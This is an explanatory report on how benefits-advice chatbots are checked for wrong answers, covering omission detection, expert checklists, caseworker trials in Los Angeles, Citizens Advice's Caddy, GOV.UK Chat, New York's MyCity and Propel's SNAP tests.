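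Some of those errors came from code that a model had written. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) found that GPT-4o sometimes failed to identify conditions and exceptions when it turned legal text into code. Having another model review the code may not be enough. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) describes a test in which conventional software found every structural fault that the researchers had planted in sets of rules. When one of 64 rules could never apply, model reviewers found it in only two or three of ten cases. The Digital Benefits Network concluded from its experiments that people must review code that models write.

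Even perfect code gives a wrong result if the inputs are wrong. In the New York system, the model lost track of which family member a question was about, though it did better when users gave names. It overlooked unusual arrangements, such as parents who don't claim the children living with them as tax dependants. When a user replied "I don't know", the system had no way to recover.

A small error in an input can change the result a lot. In a tax example from *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026), a small model copied gross receipts of $29,314 as $29,114, which changed the final result by $1,956. Software could catch that error by checking that every number the model enters appears in the user's message. This check would miss a correct number entered with the wrong meaning. Suppose a household of three has $400 a week in net income and the model enters it as $400 a month.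 The calculator returns a SNAP benefit of $688 instead of about $290. Asking the user to confirm "$400 a month" before the calculation would give them a chance to correct it.

Calculators can also give different results. PolicyEngine, which models tax and benefit rules in software, compared its SNAP results with those of another screening tool. The reasons it lists for differences include how each tool treats utility costs and whether it counts TANF cash aid as income. The two tools may also use figures from different years. A mismatch between the AI system's answer and a calculator's result is therefore a reason to reroute the question rather than replace the answer with the calculator's result.

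### One answer through all four checks

Suppose a 35-year-old Californian with $10,000 in the bank asks if she can get SNAP. She lives alone, has no disability and earns $1,800 a month. The search returns only a passage of federal text, and the model replies:

"A household may have $3,000 in countable resources, such as money in a bank account. Most pension savings don't count. With $10,000 in the bank, you are over this limit."

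The passage supports every sentence in the answer, but most households in California face no asset limit. That exception is in USDA's table of state limits. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service also mentions that many states allow more, but it does so on its page of special rules for older and disabled people. A search about a 35-year-old could easily miss that page.

| Check | What happens to this answer | What could catch the omission |
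|---|---|---|
| Retrieved text | Passes, because the text is current and supports a definite answer | A requirement for text on California |
| Claims and citations | Passes, because the passage supports each sentence | A second search for exceptions |
| Second model as judge | May pass if the judge sees only the same passage | California's rule in the judge's input |
| Calculator with federal rules only | Passes, because $10,000 is over $3,000 | California's rules in the code |
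| Calculator with California's rules | Flags it, because her savings don't count and her income is below $2,660 | – |

The claim check works as designed here but still lets a harmful answer through. The calculator catches the error only because it covers California's asset rules.

### Why omissions are harder to detect than inventions

A checker can compare an invented statement with the source, but to catch an omission it first has to think of the missing fact. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether models could identify text that had been removed from a document. They did poorly, but improved substantially when a placeholder marked each gap. A benefits service can't insert placeholders because it would have to know what was missing.

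Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, measured the problem in notes of medical consultations. They removed, added or altered a fact in complete notes, then gave language-model judges the transcript and the note. Eight designs of judge scored the flawed note below its complete version 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50% (chance) to 63% of the time when one had been removed.

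A live system has only one version of each answer to check, so the catch rate and the false alarm rate matter more. The table compares four of the methods that the researchers tried.

| Method | Omissions caught | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Score for accuracy and completeness, average of eight runs | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Yes-or-no verdict on both, average of eight runs | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| List the facts, then check each in separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% |
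| List the facts and check each in one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Asking the judge to look for omissions made it flag more notes, both with and without omissions, and it couldn't reliably tell them apart. The methods that worked replaced the open question "Is anything missing?" with many closed ones, such as "Does the note mention the patient's allergy?" Even these methods missed most omissions, and they failed when a fact missing from one section of the note appeared in another.

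Suppose 100 of 1,000 benefits answers omit an important condition. A filter with the single prompt's error rates would catch about 37 of them and wrongly flag about 56 of the 900 complete answers. The task could be harder in benefits, because the medical judges had the whole transcript, while a benefits filter may not be given the page that states the missing condition.

### A checklist for each topic

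A benefits service can avoid part of this difficulty because many users ask about the same rules. Experts can list the conditions for each topic once, so the model doesn't have to work out what is missing. Unlike the list of facts to collect from the user, this checklist covers what the reply must contain. For SNAP and savings, it might have these questions:

- Does the reply give the savings rule for the user's state?
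- If that state has a limit, does the reply mention the higher one for households with an older or disabled member?
- If the user seems to be over the limit, does the reply mention savings that don't count?
- Does a reply that discourages the user mention her right to apply anyway?

The answer to the Californian fails the first question, even though neither the answer nor the retrieved passage suggests that there is an exception. A checklist can also cover matters that a calculator can't, such as the right to a hearing after a denial. An entry for childcare support could require the answer to state the income limit, which GOV.UK Chat left out of an answer.

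The list has to be short. Fox and colleagues tried a crude version that required each note to cover all of the roughly 62 facts drawn from the consultation, and it flagged 98.7% of complete notes. Experts should include only conditions that could change what the user does, and the software should skip those that don't apply. For example, a 35-year-old who lives alone and has no disability doesn't need the limit for people aged 60 or over.

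Upkeep depends mostly on how many places the service covers. If a national service has 40 topics with six conditions each, and 30 of those 240 conditions vary by state, it has 210 national entries and 1,500 state entries (30 for each of the 50 states). At ten minutes an entry, a yearly review takes 285 hours, of which 250 are for the state entries. A service for one state could review its 240 entries in 40 hours.

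USDA's memorandum on the October 2026 amounts is dated 21 August, which left almost six weeks to update the figures. But someone has to watch for new laws and court rulings all year.

A calculator usually takes more work because programmers must write and test every rule. *Law And Order* (2026) counts 14,114 lines of solver code in OpenTaxSolver, a free US tax program, and 2,441 lines in its 2024 program for the main federal form. According to the Digital Government Hub, a US library of resources on digital benefits services, agencies and charities had trouble keeping rules current across their screening, enrolment and analysis tools even before chatbots.

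A service could reduce this work by keeping one dated record of each rule and using it for the retrieved text, the checklist and the calculator. Staff would then enter each change only once. But if they entered it wrongly, the same wrong answer would pass all three checks, so a second person should compare each new entry with the official text.

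## Trials with caseworkers and advisers who review or receive the answers

Every filter lets some wrong answers through and reroutes some questions, and many services rely on people to handle both. A caseworker may read the system's answer before passing it to a client, or she may answer a flagged question herself. Trials in Los Angeles and England suggest that a service should test how well people do each job before relying on them.

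### An experiment with right and wrong suggestions

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) measured how a chatbot's accuracy affects the accuracy of the caseworkers who use it. They built a set of 770 multiple-choice questions about SNAP in California, with four or five options each. The topics came from federal records of the mistakes that state agencies made in SNAP cases between 2017 and 2022. GPT-4 wrote the questions, and auditors who had checked SNAP cases for two states revised them. At least two auditors confirmed each answer. The 770 questions came from a pool of more than 3,400 that the researchers generated, according to *SNAP scenarios*.

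Between May and July 2025, 125 caseworkers from nonprofits in and around Los Angeles each answered 45 of the questions. They averaged about four years of experience. The researchers asked them not to use Google, chatbots or any other help. A control group of 31 saw only the questions, and the other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each one.

The researchers had generated the suggestions in advance with GPT-4o and a smaller version of it. SNAP experts had helped pick the most helpful right suggestion for each question and, if the models had produced one, the most plausible wrong suggestion. Each caseworker saw between 0 and 21 wrong suggestions, so the "chatbot" had one of ten accuracy levels from 53% to 100%. The average accuracies in the third column below follow from the number of caseworkers at each level.

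| Suggestions | Caseworkers | Average accuracy of the suggestions | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | – | 49.0% |
| 53% to 73% accurate | 26 | 63% | 57.1% |
| 80% to 93% accurate | 17 | 87% | 73.2% |
| 96% to 100% accurate | 51 | 98% | 76.3% |

The best suggestions raised accuracy by 27 percentage points. But all three groups were less accurate than the suggestions they saw, which in the last group were about 98% accurate. The suggestions made no clear difference to speed. Caseworkers took a little under 40 seconds on a typical question with or without them.

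### What a wrong suggestion does

For 35 of the questions, at least some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion. On these questions, the researchers compared the answers of caseworkers who saw a right suggestion, a wrong one or none. The last column of the table, calculated from the researchers' results, gives the share of wrong suggestions above which caseworkers would do better with no suggestions.

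| Difficulty | Questions | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Break-even share of wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 19% |
| Medium | 11 | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 44% |
| Hard | 20 | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 83% |
| All | 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% | 64% |

Caseworkers who saw a wrong suggestion from a chatbot gave the correct answer only 18.5% of the time, about half as often as those who saw no suggestion.

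Wrong suggestions did the most harm on easy questions, where caseworkers' accuracy fell by 45 points. Caseworkers gain little from a right suggestion on a question they can already answer, so suggestions on easy questions must be right more than about 81% of the time to help. On hard questions, even a poor chatbot helps because caseworkers' accuracy is already low.

The figures for each difficulty level are less certain than the overall ones. Only four of the questions were easy, and the researchers graded difficulty by how well the control group had done. Some questions counted as easy partly because that group had guessed well, which exaggerates the fall in accuracy. But the harm doesn't depend on this grading. On three questions that the researchers had chosen in advance for everyone, the control group answered 58% correctly, compared with 25% for people who saw a wrong suggestion.

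Caseworkers also struggled when the answer depended on the client's circumstances. For example, only older or disabled clients can deduct the cost of travelling to medical appointments from their income. On the four questions of this kind, the control group was right 33% of the time, and people who saw a wrong suggestion were right 7% of the time. A suggestion that is wrong for one client may be right for another, so the rule it gives can look familiar to a caseworker who doesn't check whether it applies to the client.

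### Why caseworkers also rejected good suggestions

The caseworkers couldn't tell how good their chatbot was. The correlation between its perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. On average, they thought 76% of the suggestions were right, when about 86% were. They also didn't follow an accurate chatbot significantly more often than an inaccurate one. The best predictor of whether a caseworker would accept a suggestion was how often she had accepted earlier ones.

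Caseworkers in the experiment sometimes accepted wrong suggestions (overreliance) and sometimes rejected right ones (underreliance). Over all the questions, they answered correctly 79% of the time when the suggestion was right and 18.5% when it was wrong. At these rates, caseworkers reviewing 840 released answers, of which 30 are failures, would correct about six of the failures but replace about 170 of the 810 correct answers with wrong ones.

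Gosciak and colleagues call the gap between people and accurate chatbots the "AI underreliance plateau", because caseworkers' accuracy starts to lag when the chatbot is about 80% accurate. It is less clear that their accuracy stops rising. A straight line, on which caseworkers gain 0.57 points for each extra point of chatbot accuracy, explains 45% of the variation in their scores, while separate averages for the groups in the first table explain 43%. The levelling-off is more distinct among the 63% of participants who passed an attention check, whose accuracy was 76.1% with the middle group of chatbots and 76.6% with the best. Whether or not caseworkers' accuracy levels off, the answers clients hear improve by less than the chatbot's do.

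The result is consistent with a 2024 review of experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which Gosciak and colleagues cite. The review found that people and AI systems working together tend to do worse than the better of the two alone.

### Sending flagged questions to people

Suppose a system gives 50 wrong answers in 1,000, and the filter flags 40 of them along with 95 correct answers. The service sends all 135 flagged questions to caseworkers, who answer them without help. If the caseworkers are right on 38% of the 40 questions the system got wrong, as the control group was on the 35 questions, they get about 25 wrong. If they are right on 49% of the 95 questions the system got right, they get about 48 more wrong. The filter also missed ten of the system's wrong answers, so clients receive about 83 wrong answers instead of 50.

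The next table compares this with two other destinations. In one, the caseworker sees the system's draft and has the same error rates as people in the experiment who saw suggestions. In the other, an adviser is right 95% of the time.

| What the service does with flagged answers | Errors on the 40 caught failures | Errors on the 95 false alarms | Failures the filter missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
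| Releases them anyway | 40 | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| Caseworker answers alone | 25 | 48 | 10 | 83 |
| Caseworker sees the draft | 33 | 20 | 10 | 63 |
| Adviser who is right 95% of the time | 2 | 5 | 10 | 17 |

The last three rows use the same filter, so whether it reduces errors depends only on where the flagged questions are sent. People would have to answer about 70% of those questions correctly for rerouting not to add errors.

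Caseworkers who see a flagged draft make more errors when the draft is wrong but far fewer when it is right. Showing the draft lowers the total number of errors here because most flagged drafts are right. At the experiment's rates, a service should show the draft only if fewer than about 60% of its flagged drafts are wrong. That threshold could differ in practice, since caseworkers who know that the filter flagged a draft may be more suspicious of it than people in the experiment were.

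These totals do not predict how a real service would perform. The researchers deliberately chose difficult questions, from topics on which trained agency staff had made mistakes, and participants said that only about half resembled their daily work. A random guess would have been right 20% to 25% of the time. The ban on looking things up also made the test unlike normal work, since 63% of the caseworkers normally used Google at least once a day. An adviser with the state's policy manual open should do considerably better than 38%.

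The experiment does show that a service can't assume the people who receive its rerouted questions will answer them accurately. The questions on which GPT-4o and its smaller version produced usable wrong answers were also harder than average for people, who got 38% of them right unaided, compared with 49% of all the questions. A filter that works well will therefore tend to send people difficult questions, which advisers may answer less accurately than ordinary enquiries.

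A service can measure how accurately its own advisers answer flagged questions by giving them a sample, with their usual tools and time limits, and having experts mark the replies. If advisers answer 180 of 200 correctly, their true accuracy is probably between about 85% and 94%, which is precise enough to tell whether they are above the 70% break-even point in the example.

### Nava's chatbot in daily use

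The experiment grew out of a chatbot that Nava, a US company that builds digital services for government, had developed for caseworkers. The chatbot searches policy documents to answer questions. Gosciak and colleagues tested it on the experiment's 89 different multiple-choice questions, and it got 85% right. When they asked the same questions without the answer options, it got 76% right, or about eight fewer questions. They counted many of these open replies as wrong because the chatbot dwelt on minor details and didn't answer the question. A caseworker can probably spot that kind of failure more easily than a plausible false statement.

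The pilot began in Los Angeles County in spring 2025 with Imagine LA, a nonprofit that works to reduce homelessness and poverty, according to Route Fifty's *Los Angeles turns to AI to give public benefits enrollment a boost* (2025). *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, reports that the pilot lasted 14 weeks and included 61 caseworkers at six organisations. The chatbot drew only on sources that Nava had vetted, and its answers linked to them. It was designed to respond to questions outside its scope by saying it didn't know or giving a link to the topic.

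About 65% of the caseworkers with access used the chatbot. They submitted an average of 14 prompts each, roughly one a week, and use declined over time. With 76% accuracy, a caseworker who asks 14 questions sees three or four wrong answers in the whole pilot. Even if she recognised every one, she could learn little from them about which questions the chatbot gets wrong.

Caseworkers used the chatbot most at sites where staff took an active part in training and managers kept encouraging them. Organisations that handle many short visits used it more than those that support the same clients for months. Forty percent of caseworkers would recommend the chatbot. Its Net Promoter Score, the share who would recommend it minus the share who are dissatisfied, was 11, which implies that about 29% were dissatisfied. The pilot also found signs that the chatbot made caseworkers' work less demanding, but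 the sample was too small to be conclusive.

Chen and colleagues report that the chatbot improves caseworkers' accuracy by an estimated 40% on average. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* attributes this figure to the experiment and the pilot together, but it appears to come from the experiment alone, where accuracy rose 21 points from 49%, a relative improvement of 44%. The 40% figure therefore applies to multiple-choice questions with suggestions that experts had selected, and it includes results for chatbots more accurate than Nava's. The pilot is better evidence of whether caseworkers use such a tool than of whether their clients get correct answers.

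Interviews explain some of the reluctance. Nava's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025) reports that some caseworkers feared passing on outdated rules and wanted a "last updated" date on every answer. Others preferred to check official websites, already knew the answer, or needed details of local shelters and agencies that the chatbot didn't have. Such caution may lead caseworkers to disregard correct answers, especially if they rely on their memory of a rule instead of checking it, but it is also how they would catch an outdated asset limit.

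### A supervisor who checks every draft

Citizens Advice, a network of about 250 local charities in England and Wales, had more experienced staff check the AI's answers. Its branch for Stockport, Oldham, Rochdale and Trafford developed the assistant, called Caddy, with the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), a UK government team. The charity's advisers help people with benefits, debt, housing and other problems, and trainees used to send their difficult questions to a supervisor by chat.

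With Caddy, the adviser types the question into the chat software she already uses. Caddy searches GOV.UK and Citizens Advice's own guidance, then drafts a reply with links. The draft goes to a supervisor, who approves or rejects it and can add comments. According to *Introducing Caddy*, i.AI's guide for users, the adviser sees the draft only if the supervisor approves it; otherwise, she sees the supervisor's comments. She then explains the answer in her own words to the client, who never deals with Caddy directly.

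This arrangement sends every draft to a supervisor. Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* reports that supervisors passed 80% of the drafts without revision in a pilot of four to six weeks in six local offices, and it treats this figure as the share of answers that were correct. But an approval rate doesn't measure accuracy, since a supervisor who approved 80% of drafts at random would produce the same figure. Citizens Advice's supervisors are experienced and can open the linked sources, so they are likely to do much better than chance, and better than the caseworkers in Los Angeles. The published results don't include an independent check of the approved drafts, so we don't yet know how much better.

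An office could check supervisors' approvals by having a second expert mark a sample of approved drafts without seeing the first verdict. It could also add a few drafts with known errors, such as last year's benefit rate, to the supervisors' queue and count how many they approve. The software would have to stop those drafts before they reached an adviser.

The gain in speed is clearer. The time to answer an adviser's question, including the supervisor's review, fell from ten minutes to four. Stanford Law School calls this a 50% reduction, but it is 60%. *Caddy*, a government summary of the project, reports that in a randomised trial, advisers with Caddy were twice as likely to report confidence in their advice and 1.5 times as likely to resolve the client's problem. The result on resolving problems matters more, because a more confident adviser isn't necessarily a more accurate one. In Los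 Angeles, people's sense of how accurate the chatbot was had almost no relation to its accuracy.

Reviewing every draft also created a queue. Some advisers asked to approve answers in low-risk cases themselves instead of waiting for a supervisor, and Citizens Advice began to explore this for experienced staff. Suppose half of all drafts are on low-risk topics, and supervisors would reject 5% of those, compared with 20% of all drafts. If advisers approved the low-risk drafts themselves, supervisors would have half as many to review. But for every 1,000 drafts, advisers would have to notice the problems themselves in the 25 low-risk drafts that a supervisor would have rejected.

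The Los Angeles results are a reason for caution about how an office defines "low-risk". If it chooses topics that advisers find easy, it relies on their judgement on the questions where a wrong suggestion did the most damage. Wrong suggestions were uncommon on easy questions, though, with only four of the 35 in that group. The office could settle this from its own records by checking how often supervisors reject drafts on each topic and how serious the errors are. It would be safer to define low risk by how much a mistake would harm the client than by how simple the question looks.

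Citizens Advice also planned to reduce the queue by building a bank of vetted answers that advisers could use without review. Supervisors' existing decisions supply the labels, so no separate labelling is needed. Experts would still have to recheck a sample of the approved answers, and the office would have to withdraw an answer when the rule behind it changed.

Supervisors may still have to review some answers. In *Building Caddy*, a set of questions and answers from the Scottish Council for Voluntary Organisations, Stuart Pearson of Citizens Advice called the supervisor's role "a crucial safeguard" against the model's errors, but said that Citizens Advice planned to automate consistently correct answers. He also explained that the supervisor's approval keeps Caddy within the UK's accreditation rules for immigration advice, because Caddy itself doesn't give the advice.

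Caddy now supports more than 40 local offices, and over 70 others are waiting for it. i.AI's *Building better frontline services* says that responses are sent for human checks "when needed", whereas earlier accounts said that supervisors reviewed every one. If the practice has changed, Caddy now routes only some drafts for review, and its safety depends on how the software selects them. *Building better frontline services* doesn't explain the criteria. It reports a 90% approval rating from advisers, but this measures how much they like the tool and can't be compared with the 80% of drafts that supervisors approved.

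Caddy also did worse on vague or incomplete questions, even though trained advisers wrote them. Citizens Advice planned to have Caddy ask follow-up questions and to train advisers to write better ones. A supervisor who sees only the adviser's summary can't tell if it leaves out the client's disability or who else lives in the household. She can confirm only that the draft answers the question as written, which may not be the client's question.

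### Showing confidence, warnings and sources

A service can show doubtful answers to caseworkers with a confidence score or a warning instead of holding them back. This could reduce both kinds of mistake if they relied more on answers with high scores and checked the others.

Suppose that 870 of 1,000 answers are right. At the rates in the Los Angeles experiment, caseworkers who see the answers without any labels would give about 710 correct replies. Suppose also that a filter marks 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the correct ones as doubtful. If caseworkers accept every unmarked answer and answer the marked questions without help, they would give about 865 correct replies. Nearly all of that gain comes from accepting the unmarked answers, and the total is no better than the 870 correct replies from releasing every answer without review. If caseworkers could look up the 191 marked questions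 and get 95% of them right, the total would rise to about 964.

It is doubtful that people would respond to labels in this way. Gosciak and colleagues suggest trying well-calibrated confidence scores, but they cite an experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) as evidence that scores can improve trust without improving accuracy when people and the model make similar errors. In the Los Angeles data, the questions with wrong suggestions were also hard for people, which suggests such an overlap. Showing a high score for an outdated rule would also make a caseworker more likely to accept the error.

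Some evidence supports telling people where a system fails. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) found that an AI tool raised accuracy only when people correctly understood how it performed. A caseworker may find a note that the chatbot often confuses gross and net income more useful than a score of 82%. A service would need enough marked answers to know that the note is true.

The evidence for general warnings is weaker. In a trial with members of the public that didn't concern benefits, the Behavioural Insights Team (2024) found that telling chatbot users about the risks of AI did not change their trust in it. Other research that Gosciak and colleagues review found limited evidence that warnings work, and some evidence that they reduce trust in accurate information as well.

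A warning that changes behaviour can still do harm, because it applies to every answer and most answers are right. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 answers are correct, and a warning leads caseworkers to discard a tenth of the 1,000 and reply from memory. They would discard 95 correct answers and five wrong ones. At the unaided accuracy rates from the experiment, replying from memory would replace about 48 correct answers with wrong ones and correct about two.

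Unlike warnings, sources give the caseworker a way to find the right answer. The suggestions in the experiment had no citations, but Nava's chatbot cited its sources, and caseworkers in the pilot said this made them trust it. An experiment by Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) also found that citations increased people's stated trust, according to Gosciak and colleagues, who are now testing whether citations improve caseworkers' accuracy. Citations can increase trust without improving accuracy, because someone who sees a link but doesn't open it may trust a wrong answer more, and a busy caseworker has little time to open links. In the experiment without citations, 37% of participants failed a check that required them to read the instructions closely.

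A service can make checking quicker by quoting the sentence that supports the answer. When the filter flags an answer, the label can show which part is doubtful, for example "The asset limit changed on 1 October. Check the amount." To test whether such labels help, the service can show them to a randomly chosen half of its caseworkers and have experts grade the replies both groups send to clients.

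## What public chat services for benefits have done in practice

Citizens Advice and Nava put a trained person between the model and the claimant. When a service answers the public directly, nobody corrects its answers first, so any error the filters miss reaches the claimant.

GOV.UK Chat is the best-documented service of this kind. It answers questions about UK government services, including benefits, using only guidance published on GOV.UK. The Government Digital Service, which runs the website, built GOV.UK Chat and operates it on Anthropic's Claude models.

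### How GOV.UK Chat handles a question

The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes how a language model, the question router, first classifies each message as a greeting, a request for advice, a question that GOV.UK can answer or something else. It then picks a response from a fixed set. If the question is ambiguous, the system can prompt the user to clarify it. The team added this step after the first pilot, in which some people got no answer because they phrased questions in ways that the system couldn't answer with confidence.

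When the system can answer a question, it searches GOV.UK, giving more weight to authoritative and current pages, and drafts a reply. If the guidance covers only part of the question, the system gives a partial answer and points to the closest guidance. One guardrail blocks inappropriate questions before the model writes anything, and another checks the draft before the user sees it.

| Step | Purpose given by the Government Digital Service | Likely effect on wrong answers |
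|---|---|---|
| Question router | Clearer questions, protection from harmful or irrelevant ones, and a way forward for the rest | Keeps out questions that the guidance can't answer |
| Clarifying questions | Answers to ambiguous questions | Can supply a missing fact |
| Partial answers | A balance between helpfulness and accuracy | Less guessing, though users may take part of the answer for all of it |
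| Guardrail before the draft | Safety | Small, because it sees only the question |
| Guardrail after the draft | Safety | Can withhold a misleading answer |

The team presents both guardrails as safety measures, but the second also filters for accuracy. When it blocked an answer for a journalist at the consumer organisation Which?, the journalist saw a message that the answer might be "unclear or misleading" or might amount to professional advice. The team hasn't published how the guardrail classifies a draft as misleading, or how often it does so.

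Checking the draft also slows the service. An answer takes 10.7 seconds on average, and users were more satisfied when the team simulated faster answers. Showing the start of an answer while the model writes the rest would help, but the team would first have to redesign some guardrails, because a filter can't withhold a sentence that the user has already read.

The Government Digital Service also rules out fixes aimed at particular questions, because its chat service covers so many pages that every improvement has to work across all of them. This makes it hard to use expert checklists of the conditions each answer must mention. A service that covers only a few benefits could use them more easily.

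### What the 90% accuracy figure covers

The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports on two public pilots. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a website. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the GOV.UK app over four weeks. Accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90% in the latest test, and the service now answers 88% of the questions within its scope.

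Subject experts and automated tools judged the answers, counting one as accurate only if it met every standard for published GOV.UK content. Many of the inaccurate answers dealt with only part of the question. Some of these partial answers would mislead nobody, but others would leave out a condition that decides whether someone qualifies. The 90% is an average over all topics, with no separate figure for benefits, although benefits are among the three subjects people ask about most.

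Users never see the answers that a guardrail blocks, so the 90% most likely applies to the answers that remain after filtering. If so, and if both percentages apply to the same questions, then of every 1,000 questions within scope, 792 (about 79%) get an accurate answer, 88 get an inaccurate one and 120 get no answer.

On these figures, the filters could catch anywhere from none of the failures to 58% of them (120 of 208), depending on how many of the 120 missing answers would have been wrong. If all 120 would have been right, the filters withhold 13% of the correct answers. The team could settle this by having experts grade the withheld answers too. At the same rate of missing answers, about 160 of the 1,338 in-scope questions in its review of the app pilot would have had no answer.

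Filtering alone probably doesn't explain the rise in accuracy. If the system answered every question when it scored 76%, withholding 12% of the answers, all of them wrong, would have raised the score to only 86%. Better answers must then account for the rest. The team credits its data scientists and newer models, but doesn't separate their effect from the filters'.

Users' opinions of a service are weak evidence of whether its answers are correct, because a person who gets a plausible wrong answer may be satisfied with it. The Government Digital Service reports that 73% of app users in a survey found the service useful and 64% were satisfied. These percentages appear to come from only 45 people, since they match 33 and 29 of the 45 survey responses it lists for the app pilot.

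### Questions that GOV.UK Chat can't hand over

Some people in the pilots wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their records. In March 2026 the team said it planned to add a handover to departments' support staff in the longer term. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), which announced the official launch on 14 May, still mentioned only exploring better support for people who need to contact a department. So at launch the service could ask the user a question, give a partial answer, link to a page or decline to answer, but it couldn't pass a flagged question to a person.

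That limits how much the chat service can relieve telephone lines. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* cites research suggesting that GOV.UK Chat could answer up to half of callers' questions, and reports that some government call centres take around 100,000 calls a day. If 50,000 of those callers used the chat service instead and the pilot's rates held, 6,000 would get no answer and might phone after all. Another 4,400 would get an inaccurate answer, and most of them would have no reason to phone.

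### Errors found after the launch

Between a quiet release on 26 March 2026 and the official launch seven weeks later, more than 7,800 people asked the service over 15,000 questions. The team reports that it performed as well as in the latest pilot, which would mean about 1,300 inaccurate answers if every question was within scope. The team has published none of these answers, and the known examples come from people outside the team.

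Dan Neidle, the founder of the think tank Tax Policy Associates, asked the service a series of questions for *The Times*. According to LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice*, he asked whether a £1,000 rise on a salary of £99,000 would affect his eligibility for tax-free childcare, a government top-up to what parents pay. The chatbot replied that he would still be eligible because "the scheme does not have an upper income limit". In fact, parents lose all of the support at £100,000, which would have been his salary after the rise.

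The answer left out the most important condition and also said that no such condition existed. A claim check could have caught that false statement if the search had returned the passage containing the condition. The reports don't show which passages the system used, so the fault could lie in the search, the draft or the guardrail.

Neidle also asked whether he had to declare and pay tax on two MacBooks sold on eBay for £1,300. The chatbot answered that it depended on whether the profit was subject to capital gains tax, which doesn't apply to a MacBook.

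The journalist at Which? asked the chatbot tax questions that the organisation's readers often ask. Its answer on rental income correctly gave the £1,000 tax-free allowance, the reporting limits and the registration deadline, but didn't explain that a landlord must choose between the allowance and deducting actual expenses. It also left out Making Tax Digital, a new reporting system that became compulsory in April 2026 for landlords and self-employed people with income over £50,000. When she asked about Making Tax Digital directly, the chatbot described it in detail, with the right threshold and date. The guidance clearly contained the rule and the chatbot could find it when asked, but a landlord who had never heard of Making Tax Digital wouldn't know to ask.

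The chatbot never told her how to reduce the inheritance tax on her estate. It refused twice, the guardrail blocked a third attempt, and a reworded question failed too. If the service treats these as requests for advice, which it doesn't give, the refusals are intended and probably don't count against its 88% answer rate, though to the user they look the same as a false alarm.

Ian Murray, the minister responsible, replied that the team had tested the chatbot "to essentially destruction" and that it was "much more accurate than the human context". LBC quotes no accuracy figure for government call centres to support this comparison. The government also stressed that the service gives information, not guidance. Neidle objected that it gives the impression of advice, and a reply telling someone they are "still eligible" at a specific salary is hard to read as anything but advice.

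These tests can't show that the 90% figure is wrong. Even at that accuracy, someone who asks ten typical questions has a 65% chance of getting at least one inaccurate answer, and Neidle is an expert who knows where the rules are awkward. Results from a handful of chosen questions are equally consistent with a true rate of 95% or 80%. The tests do show that the filters let through a serious error on childcare support, a subject the government used to promote the service in its launch announcement.

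### MyCity in New York

New York City launched its chatbot for business owners in October 2023 as part of MyCity, an overhaul of the city's online services. Some of the chatbot's errors concerned people on benefits. The Markup's *NYC's AI chatbot tells businesses to break the law* (2024) reports that when reporters asked if landlords had to accept tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a federal benefit that pays part of the rent, the chatbot said no. New York landlords must accept them, except in rare cases.

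Anyone harmed by that answer would be a tenant who had never used the chatbot and so couldn't report the error.

New York City promised that its chatbot would provide "trusted information" from more than 2,000 city web pages, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024). The chatbot still answered that employers could take workers' tips and that shops could refuse cash, both of which are illegal in the city. An adviser to the mayor compared the technology to the early days of MapQuest, an online map service.

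Days after the first story, *New York City's AI chatbot* (Offenhartz, 2024) reported that the city had left the chatbot on its official website. It was still there almost two years later, when a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, planned to shut it down. *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (The Markup, 2026) reports that building the chatbot's foundations cost nearly $600,000 and that no date had yet been set for its removal.

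The reporters chose their questions, as Neidle did, so the results don't give an error rate. But the questions covered basic rules a business owner could easily ask about, and the chatbot failed to give the correct minimum wage. A short test on the city's most common questions would probably have found several of these errors before the launch.

### Propel's tests with SNAP recipients

Propel limited its chat service to one problem, lost SNAP benefits, and to about 1,000 people. *Using AI to help SNAP recipients diagnose and restore lost benefits* (Guarino) describes the test, which ran for one monthly SNAP payment cycle in spring 2025. About 200,000 of the 5 million people who use Propel's app each month don't receive an expected payment, often because they haven't sent or signed a form. Many reapply, which restarts a 30-day process, when sending the form late might have been enough.

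When the app detected a missed payment, it offered the user a chat with a language model that worked from a detailed help guide. The model helped users find the cause and directed them to the right state website or phone number. If it detected that it couldn't help, it passed the case to Propel's staff, who contacted the user. Staff could also monitor the conversations live. Of the people offered the tool, 53% used it.

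Propel compared chatbot users with a randomly chosen control group and found "modest but meaningful" improvements. Users got their next payment sooner, and more of them had their benefits restored in the same month. In one respect this is stronger evidence than an accuracy score, because it includes the effect of errors that nobody noticed. If the chatbot had told many people to reapply needlessly, their payments would have come later. However, the average could still improve if wrong answers harmed only a few people.

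In a second test, with about 1,300 people in California, an online form with fixed questions and answers improved the same two outcomes. AI had written the form's code, but Propel's staff edited it before launch, and no model wrote replies to users. Guarino gives no effect sizes and doesn't compare the two tools, so it is unclear whether the chat did better than the form.

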